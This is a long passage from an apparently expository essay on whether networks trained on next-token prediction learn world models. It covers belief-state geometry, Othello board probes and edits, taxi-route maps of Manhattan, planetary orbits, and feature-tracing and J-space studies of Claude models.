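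The researchers could see that the network computed the coordinates by averaging the walker's moves. Attention gave all previous moves nearly equal weight, and opposite moves contributed opposite vectors. After right, right, up, left, for example, one "right" cancels the "left", and the average is a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up. Averaging gives the walker's position without updating it step by step. The coordinates were similar in all three versions, and later layers turned them into the different predictions that each version required.

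In the version with obstacles, three positions had identical probabilities for the next move because obstacles blocked left and right at all of them. The network still represented them as different places. This resembles the Random-Random-XOR result but may have a simpler explanation. Averaging the moves takes little computation and gives the position everywhere, so the network would have needed extra computation to discard the position in those three places.

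Sixty recurrent networks trained in the same study reached the same loss. Linear probes could also recover the coordinates from their activations, but the coordinates were mixed with much other information and did not form a separate stage. Two systems can therefore predict equally well but organize information about the world quite differently.

The position is "hidden" only in a weak sense, since adding up the moves gives it exactly. The researchers also tested the networks on every possible path without holding any back from training, so the study doesn't show how well the networks would do on paths they hadn't seen.

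### Searches in large models

Mess3 has three hidden states and Random-Random-XOR has five, and each has a vocabulary of two or three tokens, so they are far simpler than human text. Researchers have tried to bridge this gap by giving a large model artificial data, by planting a hidden variable in ordinary-looking text, and by searching the activations that ordinary text produces.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* takes the first approach. The researchers gave six openly available models, the largest with nine billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by an artificial source. They tested 40 sources, most of them designed for the study and so unlikely to appear in the models' training data. A model had to infer from the prompt both how the source behaved and which state the source was in.

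Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. In two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief state than next-token probabilities could supply. Changing the belief at the last ten positions in later layers moved the model's predictions to those the new belief implied, often about as accurately as the unaltered model predicted from the real one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

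The result is impressive for models that were never trained on these sources, but it has limits. The researchers chose sources that the models could predict well, but the largest model's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of an ideal reader who remembers the last three to five letters. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, which suggests that part of the probes' score comes from general features of the activations. The researchers could not establish whether the information beyond what is needed to predict the next token affects any later prediction.

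*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to English. Google's Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The direction in use was the hidden state. It usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to a neighbour on the ring. The text still looked natural. Since Jerpelea knew how the direction moved around the ring and could run the model under each nudge, he could calculate the ideal belief about the direction at every token.

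He then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents. A probe recovered the ideal belief from the transformer with an R² of 0.49 and picked the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for guessing. He also trained a comparison network on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. This network had no ring to learn, but it still scored an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. Most of the first network's score therefore came from detecting how each nudge affects the text, and only the remaining 0.08 came from learning where the source was likely to go next.

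The ring showed more clearly in the average activations for each of the eight directions. Jerpelea tested how well these averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best. In the comparison network, the true order did not stand out. So the new transformer had learned something about how the hidden state changes, from text that never mentioned the state. Jerpelea did not test whether the transformer used this knowledge when predicting.

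Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for representations of beliefs using ordinary web text, which has no planted variable to check the results against. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. He then looked for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would, and found 13 candidates.

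Such a shape can arise by accident if different features respond to different kinds of passage. Levinson therefore tested whether a passage's position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one set of passages, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. A second test, which involved changing the activations, was less conclusive because the random groups scored about as well as most of the candidates. Only one candidate did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person, although the label for the second-person corner was unreliable.

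Levinson calls this preliminary evidence, which seems right. The labels of the 13 candidates also limit what the candidates could show. The labels include formal and conversational style, simple and complex syntax, and the grammatical role of a word. These may be hidden states of a writer or a sentence, but none is a state of the world the sentence describes.

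## Board games, street maps and orbits: was the world behind the data recovered?

The source behind the fractal of belief states had only three hidden states. A board game or a city has many more, with exact rules for how one state follows another. Researchers can train a network only on move lists or driving directions, then compare what it learned with the real board or street map. A network trained on Othello moves represented the state of the board internally. Another, trained on taxi routes, almost always gave a legal next turn, but a map reconstructed from its routes had streets that could not exist.

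### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of tokens, one for each move, and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. They did not give the network the board, the disc colours or the rules.

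One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time. Another trained on roughly 112,000 championship games and reached 94.8%, compared with 6.7% for an untrained network. To check for memorization, the team trained a network on 20 million games that excluded every game opening at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions in games it had not seen were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

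The team then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small two-layer network, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Training had clearly made the tiles' states easier to decode, but a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself.

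Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), whereas the linear probes had been trained to predict its colour. Suppose the activations contain a number that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". When Black is about to move, +1 means a black disc, and one move later it means a white one. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

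A linear probe classified 99.6% of tiles correctly in the best layer when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% when the labels used the discs' colours. The network's encoding suits its task because, with the first set of labels, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

### Editing the board

Both teams tested whether the network uses this information by editing the activations to change a disc and checking the predicted moves. In a row that reads "empty, yours, mine", the player can trap the middle disc by moving to the empty tile. If an edit turns the middle disc into "mine", there is nothing left to trap, and the move should disappear from the predictions unless another line makes it legal.

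If the edited board allows ten legal moves, Li and colleagues take the network's ten most probable moves and count as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have learned from its training games, the average with the edit was 0.06.

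Li and colleagues had used a step-by-step search to find each edit. Nanda and colleagues instead added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, and averaged 0.10 errors, or 0.02 when they erased a disc. Writing a false board into the network thus produced the mistakes expected if the network were using that board. This result meets all three of Harding's tests (information, use and misrepresentation) and is among the clearest cases of a learned world model.

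The edits also showed that how a network used the board depended on the games it was trained on. Li and colleagues changed one tile at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

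### One board computation or many local rules

The network can't replay a whole game by updating the board after every move, as a person would, because that would take about 60 layers and it has eight. Nanda and colleagues traced some of what it does instead. In the first layer, attention copies information about earlier moves to the current position in the sequence, and a probe can then identify the empty tiles with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention operations use only the moves of the player about to move, while others use only the opponent's. The activations also mark which discs the latest move flipped, and removing that mark for one disc shifts the predictions towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped.

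Some critics object that the network may not work out the board state in a single computation. Researchers trying to reverse-engineer it found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. For example, one rule might mark the disc on B4 as flipped if the latest move was A4 and the mover already held C4. This evidence does not rule out that the network also uses a more compact algorithm.

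Nanda and colleagues had already found a sign of something similar. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few tiles are empty late in the game, and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But when the team edited the network's representation of the board in late positions, the average number of errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both a shortcut and the full board.

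The objection is right about how the network computes the board, but it does little to weaken the claim that the network represents one. Applying many local rules in parallel is a sensible way to compute a board in eight layers, and edits to the represented board change the predicted moves accordingly, however the network computed it. Such rules could still fail in unusual positions, and the probes do become less accurate towards the end of a game.

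Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised" grounding, which matches activations to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. The similarity doesn't show whether the models learned one algorithm or many local rules, since they could all have learned the same rules.

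### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with a map of Manhattan that has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The team trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NE, E". One training set contained the shortest routes between pairs of points (120 million tokens), another contained the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, to imitate traffic (1.7 billion tokens), and the third contained random walks (4.7 billion tokens).

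In all three cases, nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in more than 90% of examples. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has recovered the world behind its data. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because so few columns are full. The paper also proves that a network has recovered the rules completely if it identifies the legal next tokens exactly after every possible history. A network that is almost right about the next token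 may still be far from recovering the rules.

They therefore tested longer continuations. The **compression** test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one route and checks that the network also gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. The network fails on that pair if any turn misses the threshold. The **distinction** tests use routes that end in different states. Distinction recall, for example, looks at continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and measures the share that the network accepts after the first route but not after the second.

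The researchers also tested detours, in which a program sometimes overrides the network's turn with another legal one and the network has to carry on from there. They applied the same tests to the two Othello networks:

| Training data | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |
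| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the network trained on random walks became unreliable when detours were frequent. When the program replaced 75% of the network's turns at random, 74% of the routes were valid. This fell to 51% when the program always chose the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

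Vafa and colleagues wrote a program to draw the street map implied by a network's routes. It used real streets where possible and added a new one only when a route required it. They gave it 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks, and it drew a map where some streets labelled northwest ran east and others would need flyovers. For comparison, they ran the program on correct routes after changing a random turn in some of them, to match the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network had an incoherent map and was not just making occasional mistakes.

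A low compression score can reflect only rare violations, because a single violation in 30 continuations fails a pair and each continuation can run to dozens of turns. If violations were independent and equally likely in every continuation, a score of 0.5 would mean that only about 2.3% of continuations contained one. A model can still pass the test, as the score of 0.98 for Othello shows.

A network that perfectly predicted shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would score badly on distinction recall even if it contained a perfect map. The same is true of networks trained on championship Othello, where experts avoid many legal moves. The low scores in the table are therefore partly due to the tests measuring which moves are legal, when these networks were trained to predict only shortest routes or expert play.

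### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time, from the activations, when the taxi was there. For nearly as many, they could also recover the exact set of legal turns. Given an intersection and a turn, a linear probe picked the correct next intersection for 89% of streets.

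They then edited the taxi's position in the network's activations. In 200 test cases, the network's next turn was correct for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted random intersections. The network also contained what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

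The team traces most of the failures to how the network stores intersections. It represents more than 4,500 of them as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations, with most of the variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. This often causes no error, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. The network can also recover from an error by using its earlier positions.

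The map test made such slips more likely. Its starting points and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The taxi was therefore often still far from its goal after many moves, which almost never happened in the training data. In a new run of this test, the network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. A slip may also distort a reconstructed map more than the random changes in the earlier comparison did, because those changes left the rest of each route correct.

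The compression test has a related weakness. It penalizes a network for errors over the next few dozen turns, even when the network has correctly identified the intersection where the routes end. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations gave the same, correct intersection after both routes, but 94 pairs still failed because of errors in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

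Their explanation accounts for only part of the problem. When they reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success on rides with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, so more than a quarter of those rides still failed.

The network trained on random walks thus contains a good map that it can't always use. The networks trained on shortest routes appear to have poor maps. By the same strict standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on plain shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on routes with traffic. Both networks did, however, contain a working goal compass.

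### Predicting several tokens at once

If next-token prediction rewards a network only for predicting one step ahead, training it to predict further ahead might give it a better representation of the world. Multi-token prediction adds layers that predict the second, third and later tokens from the same activations. Two histories with the same future get similar training signals from these layers, which should make their representations more similar. After training, engineers discard the added layers and the network generates text as usual.

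*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* tested multi-token prediction on the shortest taxi routes. Predicting eight tokens at once raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.114, an increase within the margin of error. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 69.2% to 71.6%. Distinction precision, which measures whether the distinctions a network makes between two states are real, fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

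The paper also describes a harmful side effect. Suppose the training data contain only the paths A → C → E and B → D → E. When a network learns to predict E two steps after A, the training signal strengthens every step that leads to E. In a small test model, this strengthened A → D, a connection that does not exist. On random graphs, networks that predicted four tokens gave such nonexistent connections only about 0.01% probability, but this was about four times as much as networks that predicted one token.

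To limit this effect, the researchers also trained the network to predict its own activations at the later positions, which depend on the actual steps in between. With eight tokens, the compression score rose to 0.143 and the share of valid routes with detours rose to 73.3%, but the network was still far from having a correct map. This is consistent with the proof in *The Belief State Transformer* that predicting a fixed number of tokens doesn't guarantee a belief state.

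Beckmann and colleagues trained two smaller networks on random walks, one with ordinary next-token prediction and one with Teoh and colleagues' method, which also predicts the next activation vector. With the extra objective, the share of streets that a probe could recover rose from 82% to 95%, and the network confused intersections about half as often. Success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The training objective affects the map, but in these experiments the choice of routes mattered far more.

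### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has learned something it can apply to a new task. Their historical example is Johannes Kepler, who could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things.

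The researchers simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer on the coordinates of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small dataset that gave the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces.

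The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

They also made the idea into a general test. In Othello, for example, an experimenter gives every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trains the network on a few labelled games, and looks at its answers for other games. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two scores:

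respecting state = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishing state = P(different answer | different boards)

A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal next moves. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards the next token rather than the board.

These results are compatible with the successful edits to the board. As in the Random-Random-XOR experiment, the final layer may keep only the information needed to predict the next token. A network could therefore track the whole board in its middle layers and still favour legal moves when trained on a new task. Beckmann and colleagues also found that grouping states by their legal moves can coexist with an accurate map.

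The orbit test requires more than good prediction does. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every planet keeps to a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's rules are enough to predict its position. According to the theory of causal states, a perfect predictor must track the ellipse and the planet's place on it, but it doesn't need to represent a force. The size of the force also depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit in this simulation.

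But the direction of the force and the way it weakens with distance follow from how the orbit bends, so a network with a general grasp of motion should have learned them easily. The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions are merely inaccurate. The study provides good evidence that accurate prediction did not give this network Newton's concepts, but less evidence about whether the network tracked the state of each orbit.

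### Coverage, states and strictness

The taxi experiments suggest that the choice of training routes was the main cause of failure. The dataset with traffic has 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest-route dataset, but the network trained on it did no better on most tests. The random-walk dataset has less than three times as many tokens as the traffic dataset, yet a network of the same size did far better when trained on it. Random walks reach the same intersection by many different routes, including inefficient ones, and the shortest-route data leaves out most of these. Next-token training does not constrain what a network does after a route that never occurs in the training data, and the tests and detours consist largely of such routes. In Othello, training on random games also worked better than training on expert games, but there were about 180 times as many random games.

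Difficulty seems to depend more on how much a network must learn separately than on the number of states. A taxi can be in about 21 million states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination. An Othello board has up to 3⁶⁴ arrangements (about 3 × 10³⁰), though legal play reaches only some of them. The Othello network still did better than the taxi network. An Othello board consists of 64 tiles with three possible values each, and the same rule applies everywhere. Manhattan has no such rule, so a network has to learn thousands of streets one by one and fit them into limited space.

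A single network's result can also depend on how strict the test is. The one trained on random walks scores 100% on compression if the test covers only the next turn and 50% if it covers whole routes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, on puzzles about who sits where among three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer. They then gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans and asked whether a further clue was possible. In 79% of the situations they tested, GPT-4 answered differently for the two sets on at least one of five further clues. Errors like these would make a navigation program unreliable, but they don't show that GPT-4 had no representation of the seats.

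## Measurements inside large models trained on human text

Researchers could check the Othello and taxi networks against the real board and the real street map. Human text has no comparable reference, because no one can list all the facts, beliefs and habits that shaped it. But researchers do know many individual facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, that "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit", and how many characters a line of text contains. They can look for representations of these facts in a large model's activations, change those activations, and see whether the output changes to match. They can also trace which activations led the model to a particular word.

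### Places and dates

Some early experiments tested whether a model's activations represent the situation a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used linear probes to label statements about the situation as true, false or unknown from the activations alone. In its example, a text about a chest and a key, the statements include "the chest is empty" and "the chest contains the key". The probes could recover this kind of information at different points in the text.

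Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for facts that a model would have to learn in training. They ran the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places around the world and 0.86 on places in the United States, but only 0.36 on places in New York City. Similar probes recovered the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines.

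A probe could produce such a map even if the activations recorded only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn each country's location during training. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained the probe on places in every country but one and tested it on the missing country. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned the layout and the probe had learned only how to convert it to degrees. They add that a hierarchy of features for regions could still explain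 the result.

They also experimented with a neuron in the smallest model whose activity varied with a work's release date. When they held it at different values in prompts such as "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a famous song, a film and a book. Three examples are not many, but they are evidence about what the model uses, which a probe can't provide.

### What controls can and can't fix

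A control task is one way to test whether a probe is learning a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. An experimenter assigns every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "table" is always a 3 and "run" is always a 7, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe's success on them shows how much it can memorize. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

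*Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much the activations add to a baseline. One probe receives only the baseline, for example the word itself, and another receives both the baseline and the activations. Only the second probe's improvement over the first is credited to the network. Li and colleagues similarly require that no equally simple function of the input could have recovered a world model. Geography partly fails that requirement, since counts of which place names occur together also give rough coordinates. But Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier studies of this kind covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

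The result also depends on the probe. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the choice of classifier, its starting values and the training method all affect the estimate. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) warns that these pitfalls can lead to premature or incorrect claims, and that good practice requires large, systematic sets of experiments.

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe found. Showing that requires an intervention, as it did with Mess3. A probe also finds only what a researcher thought to look for, and researchers may not know which quantities a network trained on human text computes.

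### Tracing features through a model

Feature tracing starts from the network instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model their employer, Anthropic, had released in 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes each position separately. This second network has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is active. One feature may respond to mentions of Texas, and another may raise the probability of words that rhyme with "it".

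For a given prompt, the team then draws an attribution graph. Each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another, or to the output. The full graph is too complicated to read, so a program removes the weak connections and a researcher groups related features by hand.

The graph describes the imitation, which doesn't exactly match the original model. The team adds correction terms for the difference, but nobody can interpret them. The method also copies the attention weights from the original model without explaining them. In one example, an important step worked by changing these weights, so the graph didn't show it. For these reasons, the team treats a graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing features in the original model.

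Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They present the published cases as successes that show a mechanism can occur, not as a fair sample of how the model works.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

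The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that raise the probability of "Austin". The other was a shortcut that operated at the same time. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

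In the most informative test, the team changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which features responded to California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, turned off the Texas features and turned on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin would not produce this answer, but a step that looks up the capital of whichever state is active would. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but the team had to activate their features more strongly.

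Another of the team's experiments bears on the objection that "Texas" is only one more word in a web of associated words. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the computation were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, the model answered with each language's word for the opposite of "hot". So at least part of the computation works on something that "small", "petit" and "小" have in common, not on word sequences in any one language. This counts against the claim that the model only has statistics about word forms, but it doesn't answer Bender's objection about reference, since a system could connect three vocabularies without any contact with small things.

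The size of some interventions is a reason for caution. To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, the team had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. A change that large could push the model into a state it never reaches by itself, although its answers were sensible.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

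Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which activated features for the two candidate words. These features then affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving animal. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

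They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, chosen at random, and let the model write the second line. It ended the line with the word they had activated 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model normally ended with "the peaceful night", but with "green" activated it wrote about a meadow. In the carrot poem, activating "green" worked only at the line break.

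A program that predicts one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. Next-token training can reward this, since a network that has already selected a rhyme can predict the words before it more accurately. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining alone would have produced this planning. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the imitation had no features for the words the model planned.

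### Counting characters to end a line

In emails, old source code and court rulings, lines often break before they reach a fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to predict where the line ends. This skill is useful in pretraining, and even very small models can learn it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

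In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the element were number 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. A reader can see where the line ends, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has.

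The model first counts the characters in the current line. In the first two layers, several attention operations attend to the last line break and estimate the count from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, with adjustments for unusually long or short tokens. Five operations in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven across both layers account for 97%.

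The model stores the count as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, a little like a coiled spring. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. A straight line would need either a very large range of values or very small differences between neighbouring counts, and 150 separate directions would take up too much of the residual stream.

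The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which the model stores on a similar curve at each line break. A simplified version with a circle shows why. Put count *i* at angle *iθ* and width *k* at angle *kθ*. If an attention operation turns the count by a further *mθ*, the inner product of the two points, which attention uses as its score, is

cos((k − i − m)θ)

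Within the range that matters, the score is largest when k − i = m, meaning exactly *m* characters remain. If the two numbers were represented along a straight line, the score would be their product, which has no peak at any particular distance. Gurnee and colleagues found operations that turn the model's actual curve in this way. Several work together, each turning it by a different amount, because one alone would not distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

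Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. When the researchers computed that boundary from average activations and applied it to real text, a place with a line break ranked above a place without one 91% of the time.

The researchers tested this explanation by erasing the six dimensions, which made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the stored count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also found an error that the explanation predicts. In files that list changes to source code, two "@" signs can mark a place where a new count should start. When the researchers put those signs into the aluminum text, where they mean nothing,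 the counting operations attended to them as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted that the line would end. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a much smaller effect, and the disruptive ones mostly came from code.

The team first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone, and failed. They didn't know to separate the current count from the width of the line, or that the width is stored only at line breaks. Yet a linear probe for the count reaches an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. A researcher who relied on that result alone would have misunderstood how the model stores the count.

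### Words the model is ready to say

The Dallas result was a single prompt. A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), repeated this kind of experiment on many prompts and newer models. It introduces a method for finding the activations that would lead a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. At a given layer, the researchers compute

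J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here *h*(layer, *t*) is the residual stream at position *t*, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same or a later position. The fraction is a derivative that measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. Averaging over a thousand prompts captures the usual effect of a change and smooths out effects specific to one text. Combining J with the model's usual last step gives one direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these directions can make up.

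Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The direction for "spider" is strongly active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions with a known unspoken step, replacing that step produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

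Exchanging the unspoken steps, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, such as "8", by about 17% of its depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", so that the exchange inserts the answer directly.

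The researchers also found each unspoken step by a second method, averaging the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Only 10% to 15% of what this method found lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping all the rest changed it in 28%, or 6% when the J-space was also kept fixed. So most of what a probe can read about a fact may have little to do with how the model uses it in this kind of task.

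A model can also use the same information differently in different tasks. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do that. The result was similar for line breaks. When the model only had to continue a text of fixed width, no count appeared in the J-space, and changing the directions for numbers didn't move the break. When it had to say how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same change altered its answer from 46 to 65.

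The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, leaving alone the words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero at the strongest setting, but most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that did change depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without those directions, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

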